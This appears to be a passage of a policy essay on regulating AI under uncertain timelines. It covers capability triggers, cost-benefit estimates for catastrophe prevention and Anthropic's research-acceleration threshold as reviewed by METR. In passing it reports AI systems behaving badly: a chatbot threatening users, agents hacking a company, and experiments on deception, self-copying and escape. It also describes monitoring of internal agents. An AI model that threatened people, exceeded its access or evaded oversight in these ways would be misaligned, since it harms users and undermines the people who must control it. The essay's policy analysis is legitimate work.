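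Liability, like Amodei's waiting period, works without a forecast. The EU will rely on it more heavily from 9 December, when strict product liability rules take effect (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability should discourage ordinary carelessness, but it is a weak deterrent to the largest catastrophes because no company can pay more in damages than it owns.

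The companies' appeals have so far produced only a voluntary accord, which they signed at the White House on 29 September. Legislation has become more likely since the Democrats' victories in the November midterms, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

### Assumptions about warning time

Most of these measures apply to models based on what they can do or how much computing power was used to train them. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes another federal bill of this kind, with the same 10^26 threshold as California's. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks.

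People who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can support the same law if it applies only when a model passes a test for dangerous capabilities. But any such law still involves a guess about how much time will pass between a model passing the test and the harm occurring.

| Measure | Trigger | Assumption about timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 training operations | Legislators can read the disclosures and still act in time |
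| EU AI Act | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models | Developers can find and reduce the risks in time |
| US order | Score on a classified cyberattack test | Defenders can prepare within about 30 days |
| Proposed US ban | Human-level performance in many fields | Officials can recognise such a system before it does harm |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable model | People can learn enough about it in 60 to 90 days |

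Computing thresholds can also go out of date, as the estimates for breaking RSA did, so a model below today's threshold may eventually be as dangerous as one above it. Europe and California have ways to update their definitions, but someone has to notice that a threshold is out of date and act on it.

Choosing when a law takes effect also involves a guess about AI timelines. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, and gave them until 2028 to begin. The delay is very probably harmless if the LEAP panel is right about when AGI will arrive, but if the AI Futures Project is right, there is about an even chance that the first audit will come too late.

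## Cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe when the probabilities are judgments

A finance ministry that divides money between AI safety research, hospitals and dikes needs an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because it has to compare what each would prevent. A law that applies when a model passes a test can work without one. The ministry can start from tide records when it estimates the benefit of dikes, but every available probability of an AI catastrophe is somebody's judgment.

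Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis even when the probabilities are judgments. They think it already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if the analysis leaves out benefits to future generations.

### Counting only people alive today

Their calculation covers AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, for the United States over ten years.

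1. Take Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17%. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade.
2. Count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion or so people. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years (5/9 × 1.85%), roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
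3. Assume that a package of protective programmes costs $400 billion and lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
4. Use a value of a statistical life of $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. The lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid everything at the start and all the benefits came at the end. That leaves $646 billion.

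Americans who are already alive would get about 80% of the years of life saved, and so $517 billion of benefits for $400 billion of costs. These estimates use deliberately cautious inputs. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits come to about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

The final sum depends only on how far the programmes reduce the risk, not on Ord's estimates of its size. Those estimates only make a cut of 0.1 percentage points look modest, since it is about 5% of the total. The 0.1-point figure is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence as well as ours does, and claiming that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. With the cautious inputs, the package's benefits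 to people alive today fall below its cost if the true figure is below about one in 1,300.

The result for the whole package is also weak evidence about AI. AI accounts for more than half of the risk Ord estimates but receives at most $10 billion of the spending. Most of the rest pays for pandemic defences, which can be justified from past pandemics without a forecast. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic programmes would cost. There is no comparable record for AI. Still, with the same cautious inputs, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it had a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

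### Why they leave out future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, often argue for reducing extinction risk by counting the people who would never be born if humanity died out. There could be so many of these people that the argument justifies almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk. In Shulman and Thornley's examples, a government could pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky fields, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Most people care to a limited degree about whether future generations exist, so a government that tried this would lose voters' support. Shulman and Thornley accept government spending on refuges that mainly help later generations, but only as much as present citizens are willing to pay.

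They also expect cost-benefit analysis to reduce extinction risk by almost as much as the more demanding policy would, which is hard to check. A policy that is good for voters may still not be popular with them. For example, the Americans in Healy and Malhotra's study gave presidents no credit for disaster preparedness that saved about $15 for every dollar spent.

### How much the date matters

The calculation above puts all the benefits at the end of ten years. To let the date vary, call the loss from a catastrophe L, the hazard rate h and the discount rate r. If all three stay constant, the expected loss in today's money is:

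L × h / (h + r)

A median of 25 years gives h = 0.0277. At a discount rate of 3%, the expected loss is 0.0277 / 0.0577, or 48% of L.

| Median date | Expected loss at 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 0.82 L | 0.66 L |
| 25 years away | 0.48 L | 0.28 L |
| 50 years away | 0.32 L | 0.17 L |

Moving the median from 5 years to 50 reduces the expected loss by a factor of only 2.6 at the lower rate and 4 at the higher one. The difference between actual AGI forecasts changes the expected loss even less. At 3%, the AI Futures Project's median of about a year gives an expected loss of 0.96 L, and the LEAP panel's median of about 31 years, which allows for AGI never arriving, gives 0.43 L.

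If the median is for the arrival of AGI, the loss must also be multiplied by the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe, and people often disagree about that chance by a factor of ten or more. Someone who expects AGI in 50 years and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe has an expected loss of 3.2% of L. Someone who expects it in 5 years but thinks the chance is 1% has an expected loss of 0.8% of L. The first person has almost four times as much to gain from removing the danger, despite expecting AGI much later.

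These ratios apply to spending only if a dollar removes the same share of the expected loss whatever the date of the catastrophe, which is the weakest assumption. Protection that takes ten years to build can't prevent a catastrophe before year ten. The next table uses the 3% rate and assumes that protection works perfectly once it is ready.

| Median date | Total expected loss | Avoidable with a 2-year lead time | Avoidable with a 10-year lead time |
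|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 0.82 L | 0.59 L | 0.15 L |
| 25 years away | 0.48 L | 0.43 L | 0.27 L |
| 50 years away | 0.32 L | 0.29 L | 0.20 L |

A ten-year programme is worth more to someone whose median AI timeline is 25 years than to someone whose median is 5 years, who should look for a faster option.

The formula also assumes that the danger from AGI does not depend on when it arrives. If AGI arrives early, researchers will have had less time to make it safe, so the danger may be greater. The date would then matter more than it appears to in the tables.

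### Economists' estimates for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers AI alone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones, a Stanford economist, assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. In his model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year over that decade. Across 10 million runs with different inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Gilson (2026) reports a more modest version of the conclusion, that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

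The high figures don't fit Jones's inputs. By his valuation, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158%. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the first dollar would yield about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend in the main scenario would be zero.

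That doesn't make AI safety research a waste of money, because its value depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate only half of the removable risk. At that rate, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, less than a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the same sum spread over three hazards, and neither figure comes from a measurement.

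The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying AI by more than a year. In a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgments, no policy can meet both goals if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of immediate extinction people should accept for much faster economic growth. Their answer depends on μ in the Ramsey formula, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk is 45% if μ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 (their text misprints this as 0.0028%) and about 0.001% if it is 2. Freeman and Groom chose a μ of 1.25 for the British Treasury. Growiec and Prettner advise caution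 because economists estimate μ mostly from ordinary choices about money, which may reveal little about people's attitude to extinction.

All these models also take for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, an assumption that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions.

### Several catastrophes at once

A country that spent a sixth of its GDP on AI risk would have much less left for other hazards. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that assessing large catastrophes one at a time can be a mistake, even when preventing each would be worth its cost.

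In one example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, and preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Welfare at each date is minus one divided by consumption, so a total closer to zero is better.

| Society prevents | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
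| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

When neither catastrophe has been prevented, preventing either one is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%. But a society that has already paid to prevent one is poorer now and will be less poor later, so preventing the second is worth only 33% of what remains. The best choice is therefore to prevent exactly one.

Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real hazards, which did not include AI. With μ at 2, society should prevent all of them except a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With μ at 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, although protection against any one of those three would be worth its cost if considered alone.

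This is a serious problem for Jones's larger figures, and for any halt to AI development that would greatly reduce economic growth. It hardly affects small budgets. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13% of American GDP a year, which is too little to change the value of other protection.

The example also concerns catastrophes that make people poorer. The second danger then makes preventing the first more valuable, because poorer people need their remaining income more. If the second danger might kill everyone, it would make preventing the first less valuable, since the people saved might not live to benefit.

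### Whether governments should use these probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government must be able to explain to the public any probability it acts on. Extinction by AI has no base rate, and nobody has a theory for estimating its probability, the way physics helps estimate the probability of an asteroid strike.

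The remaining reason to trust these estimates is that some forecasters have good records, but Narayanan and Kapoor think records can't show whether the estimates are reliable, because scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating a very small risk. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

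The forecasts also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

More recent figures are no easier to interpret. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. They gave each risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 70%. The study warns against adding up the probabilities, because the risks are probably correlated and it did not assess their combined chance. But the estimates support Narayanan and Kapoor's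 suspicion that such surveys mostly measure how worried people are.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson, a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and that regulators have long acted without precise odds, for instance on climate change and pandemics. The Montreal Protocol is another good example, since governments signed it before they knew what had caused the ozone hole.

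Tokson's defence of the probabilities is weaker. He suggests separately estimating the chances that people build superhuman AI, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. The evidence would include chatbots that misbehave and native animals that died out after invasive species arrived. But these estimates are judgments, so multiplying them only produces another judgment. Tokson also says most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, but Jones notes that the median in a large survey was 5% or 10% depending on the question.

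Narayanan and Kapoor are right that probabilities based on judgment can't justify a costly policy that makes sense at a risk of 5% but not at 0.5%. But leaving the risk out, as with the social cost of carbon, amounts to setting it at zero, and there is no better evidence for zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far, and favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think these would probably increase the risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and one reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident.

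Officials can make some progress without choosing a probability by asking how high it would have to be to justify a programme's cost, as in the ozone example. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise certainly happen is worth $646 trillion to the United States. The last column below gives the risk of an AI catastrophe per decade at which a programme's benefits begin to exceed its costs.

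| Cost over ten years | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even risk per decade |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.15% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 0.015% |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 10% | 4.8% |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 50% | 0.96% |

Assuming a constant rate, the risk from AI per decade is about 1% on Ord's estimate, about 0.4% on the tournament's median expert estimate, and 0.05% on its median superforecaster estimate. A $10 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile on all three estimates. The $3.1 trillion programme is worthwhile only on Ord's, and only if it removes half of the risk. The share of risk a programme would remove is as much a guess as the risk itself, so a careful government would start with cheap programmes and try to measure what they achieve.

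Some choices are the same whichever probability is right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that needs more computing power for safety research and can take it from its customers or from its work on stronger models. In the model, taking it from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the danger is high, or from 25% to 14% if it is lower. The same test determines which source is cheaper in both cases, and it depends on how much of the company's computing power can serve customers once development is finished.

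## Whether to act on AI now, wait or prepare

A programme that is worth its cost today may be worth more if it starts in five years, when people better understand the risks it must guard against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice between acting now and waiting the "evidence dilemma", because AI develops faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarises the argument that a government that acts too early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

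AI companies produce much of the evidence about AI and decide how much of it to publish, so a government's rules partly determine what it will learn. London's planners face a similar choice but don't have this problem, because nobody owns the evidence about the sea.

### How much evidence to require

People who call for evidence-based AI policy mostly want governments to delay costly rules until the evidence is strong. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy" (quoted by Casper and colleagues).

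This standard does not necessarily mean waiting for people to die. Health officials rely largely on trials and observational data, but economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. Supporters of the approach want regulators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine. They distinguish harms that AI already causes, such as scams and fake sexual images, from possible harms for which there is only partial evidence, such as biological attacks and loss of control. In 2025 they put AI-enabled hacking in the second group. A year later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so the evidence for such risks can strengthen quickly.

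In the meantime, they propose that governments encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose their safety practices, track harm after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also favour defences that work whether or not AI adds to the danger, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before and that companies choose to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind it. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those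 successes.

They also point out that industries have long used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The 2024 article had 17 authors, and it didn't disclose that five of them had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. A note added later said several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not which ones.

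This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the demand for evidence is wrong. Scientists already had strong evidence in 1965 that smoking was harmful, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a global catastrophe.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both want rules that produce evidence. The harder cases are dangers that researchers can't study realistically. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 experiments on behaviour such as deception and self-copying, and found that none reliably showed what AI would do in the real world. The experiments also covered only systems available up to mid-2025. Responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic experiment on the most dangerous abilities. For example, they can't release an AI system onto the internet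 to find out whether it would escape.

It makes sense for the evidence a regulator requires to depend on how much burden a rule imposes and how hard it is to repeal. A requirement to report test results needs little evidence because it imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, while a ban on training larger models needs much more. A regulator who required equally strong evidence for every risk would probably never act on loss of control, even if the danger were real.

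### Measures that do not depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues separate robust measures, which make sense whenever AI arrives, from those that depend on its timing. The robust measures include hiring technical experts, building the ability to test AI systems, tracking trends and setting up forums for international coordination. Imposing strict safety requirements in the near future makes sense only if AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs only if it arrives late. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them.

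They also match each area of policy to a different signal.

| Area | Signal to act on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What AI systems can do, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research and innovation | None; support continues whatever the forecast | Laboratories and skilled staff take years to build up |
| Jobs and wages | Measured job losses, pay and productivity | Disruption will probably unfold over years |

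The advice for security is to plan for the earlier plausible dates, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building test facilities too soon. For jobs, payments should start when the signal appears, but governments have to set up the benefit systems beforehand.

The innovation row is not entirely neutral, because public money for AI research could bring advanced AI forward. That is a benefit to someone who mainly fears falling behind China but a drawback to someone who thinks safety research needs more time. Robust measures also take time to put in place. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AI companies' shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready, and they suggest that governments prioritize what they can do quickly.

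In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a broader case for preparing. They oppose leaving safety to the market because companies under competitive pressure will spend too little on it. They also oppose imposing strict precautionary rules now, because a government can't tell which rules it needs until it knows what the risks are. They think the government should instead start building the capacity to regulate well later, because building it takes a long time. In the terms of the Thames plan, the government would be paying for option value.

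Their list includes:

- reporting requirements, and officials who know how to handle the information
- protection for whistleblowers at AI companies
- secure channels for sharing information with allies
- legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute
- government testing of models before release
- security standards to stop thieves from copying models.

A hypothetical example shows how much this capacity could help. Suppose a clear warning arrives, and the hazard rate is 10% a year from then on. A government that starts from nothing needs six years to hire staff, pass laws and test its methods, so it has a 45% chance of being too late. One that already has the staff and powers needs one year, which lowers that chance to about 10%.

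Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for government testing, which could be mandatory under their proposal. They also argue that if transformative AI may be near, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. This argument goes too far, because a finance ministry could not use it to choose between two programmes. Sarma and colleagues also warn that such reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending.

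### Spreading effort across dates

In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord recommends a portfolio of projects aimed at different dates. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little to prepare for early arrival, and should give it somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies. But specialists in AI risk may have gone too far in that direction and neglected work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

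Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He forecasts a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, a smaller loss than many people assume. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world will also be different. Other companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips. A plan that depends on today's companies or politicians may be useless by then.

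One argument for putting most effort into preparing for early arrival is that people will be least prepared then. If AI arrives in 2028, the work done now will be nearly all there is, whereas a later arrival would allow many more people to work on the problem, with better knowledge of the systems they have to control. Ord partly accepts this argument, agreeing that the field is probably more neglected now than it will be later.

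If the chance of early arrival is one in five, an hour of work on that case has to be four times as useful as an hour on late arrival to have the same expected value (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A difference that large is possible in such a small field. At the AI Futures Project's roughly even odds of arrival in the next 13 months, the two hours would only have to be about equally useful.

Even so, a government shouldn't put all its effort into one timeline. The first workable emergency plan is much more useful than the tenth, and some preparation for 2040 takes so long that it has to start soon. An individual researcher can reasonably specialise in one timeline if others cover the rest.

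### What acting too early costs

David Sacks objects to Amodei's plan because compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. A $5 million audit takes 10% of the revenue of a company with $50 million in sales, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules could discourage developers from releasing models that anyone can download, which would concentrate power in a few companies. Such rules could also block defensive uses of AI, such as in cybersecurity.

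They note that these costs are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The benefits of prevention are equally hard to see, as Dutch governments know from the floods their dikes prevent. Neither side should win the argument just because its losses are more visible.

Early rules may also target the wrong technology. Ord remarks that large language models didn't exist nine years ago. A law written then to control advanced AI would probably have targeted something else. Thresholds based on training computation already have this problem. Xavier notes that many recent improvements come from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Letting an agency update the definitions reduces this risk, but it gives officials more discretion and companies less certainty.

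A warning that names a year can damage the credibility of the people who gave it. Ord argues that most people treat the named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Because so many people took *AI 2027* as a prediction, Ord expects some of them to dismiss its authors when 2027 comes. The authors' November forecasts have increased this risk. Even if their probabilities are exactly right, there is a roughly even chance that 2027 will end without AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Governments might then ignore the next warning, even though a 50% forecast isn't shown to be wrong when the event doesn't happen.

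### Triggers on paper

Triggers are meant to avoid these costs by delaying expensive measures until something observable happens. Xavier wants them to work automatically. If a specified ability or pattern of misuse appeared, public bodies would restrict access, call in independent reviewers or suspend the system.

Sarma and colleagues are more doubtful, because past milestones did not change policy much. They give three reasons: it is hard to specify a threshold in advance, people dispute its significance once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They therefore want triggers that make officials reconsider their assumptions, not ones that commit them to a response. This avoids drastic action on a false alarm, but officials can hold a review and then do nothing.

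Their examples show how hard it is to write a clear threshold. They say governments should rethink forecasts of long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

By METR's 80% measure, the best model in May 2026 could handle tasks of about three hours, far short of several weeks. But Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, in late 2025, Anthropic said its Claude model had worked alone for more than 30 hours and built an entire workplace chat app. A programmer would probably need weeks to do that. If this counts, AI had met the software condition before Sarma and colleagues published it.

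It is no clearer whether the research condition has been met. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The share was over 90% when it also included work in which Claude did large parts under close direction. Depending on what "substantially" means, AI had therefore either gone about halfway to the 50% threshold or passed it long before.

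### Anthropic's threshold

The best test of a trigger so far came from Anthropic, which had set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In 2025 the company said that a model that caused too much acceleration would need new security protections before release, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. According to Rodriguez, the more recent plan was to monitor everything that happens inside the company's AI development and make its models much harder to steal by the time it crossed the threshold.

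Anthropic could change its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the version adopted in early 2026 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

In May, months before the measurement problem mattered, the outside reviewer METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about the risks of automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

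In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", so the company had not crossed the threshold. In November METR published a calculation from Anthropic's private figures that put the speedup at a factor of 1.97. In a post that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and judged that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

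Others disagreed about the number. Ord argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he argued, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the main part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

No available measurement could have distinguished a true figure of 1.97 from one of 2.03, since METR's statistical margin alone ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger based on such an uncertain figure has to specify how to treat the uncertainty. A rule to act once the figure might plausibly be 2 would have required action in November, while a rule to act only once it was almost certainly above 2 would not have. Anthropic's August statement used a single estimate, which makes it easy to stay just below the threshold.

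Anthropic addressed the question soon afterwards in a filing for its stock market listing, but accounts of the filing conflict. Rodriguez writes that the company said it had crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expected from its next models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says only that the company might reach it soon and had not found that any current model exceeded it. The difference may depend on whether future models count. Investor protection rules, rather than an AI law, prompted the disclosure.

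Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. UA.News adds that it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who replied to METR, had promised a report within weeks on how the company measured up to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

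Some of the planned monitoring already existed. Mint reports that by August about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people examined about 50 of them. Rodriguez considers stopping the best-resourced hackers part of the promise, but it is much less clear whether the company's security could do that.

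The threshold helped because it gave outsiders a specific claim to check and made the question harder for Anthropic to ignore. But it did not produce a prompt, predictable response. Anthropic had set the threshold, held the data, judged whether it had crossed the threshold, and could change the consequences of doing so. It also faced competitors with no such rule.

### Whether the warning would come in time

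Anthropic's progress began to speed up in October 2025, and METR told the public 13 months later, in November 2026. In California, 15 months passed between the veto of the state's first AI safety bill and the second taking effect. A legislature that started work when METR published and moved as fast as California would have a law in force in February 2028, 28 months after the acceleration began. At twice the old pace, those 28 months would bring as much progress as 56 months did before.

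Whether 28 months is too slow depends on the forecast. The LEAP panel's figures give about a 3% chance that AGI arrives before February 2028, while the AI Futures Project's give roughly even odds that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks by then.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Outsiders couldn't see Anthropic's unreleased models, which provided much of the evidence of acceleration. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and many experts were still surprised in November. UA.News reports that even Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to again.

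Governments could get earlier warning by requiring companies to measure, in a standard way, how much of their research is automated. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and they expect companies to be reluctant to publish such figures unless others do too. Anthropic now plans to publish its own regularly, but a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the figures become embarrassing.

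McCandlish's worry about helping competitors is a reason not to publish the redacted details, but it doesn't rule out showing them to a regulator who must keep them secret. A government evaluator with a legal right to METR's full findings could check them without helping competitors, provided the government could protect the findings from spies.

Earlier warning won't be enough if governments still take years to respond. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June shows how quickly a government can act when it already has the power, but export controls are imprecise and were written for a different purpose. Legislators could instead pass a law now whose requirements take effect only when independent evaluators confirm a specified acceleration in AI development. Those requirements could be stronger security, more frequent reports or a pause before the next model.

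Such a law would cut the delay from years to weeks, but it would also give the evaluators a lot of power. A mistaken finding could halt useful work at a company that had done nothing dangerous, and a future government might use the powers to punish a company it disliked. Legislators would therefore have to decide in advance who measures the acceleration, how much uncertainty to tolerate and how a company can appeal.
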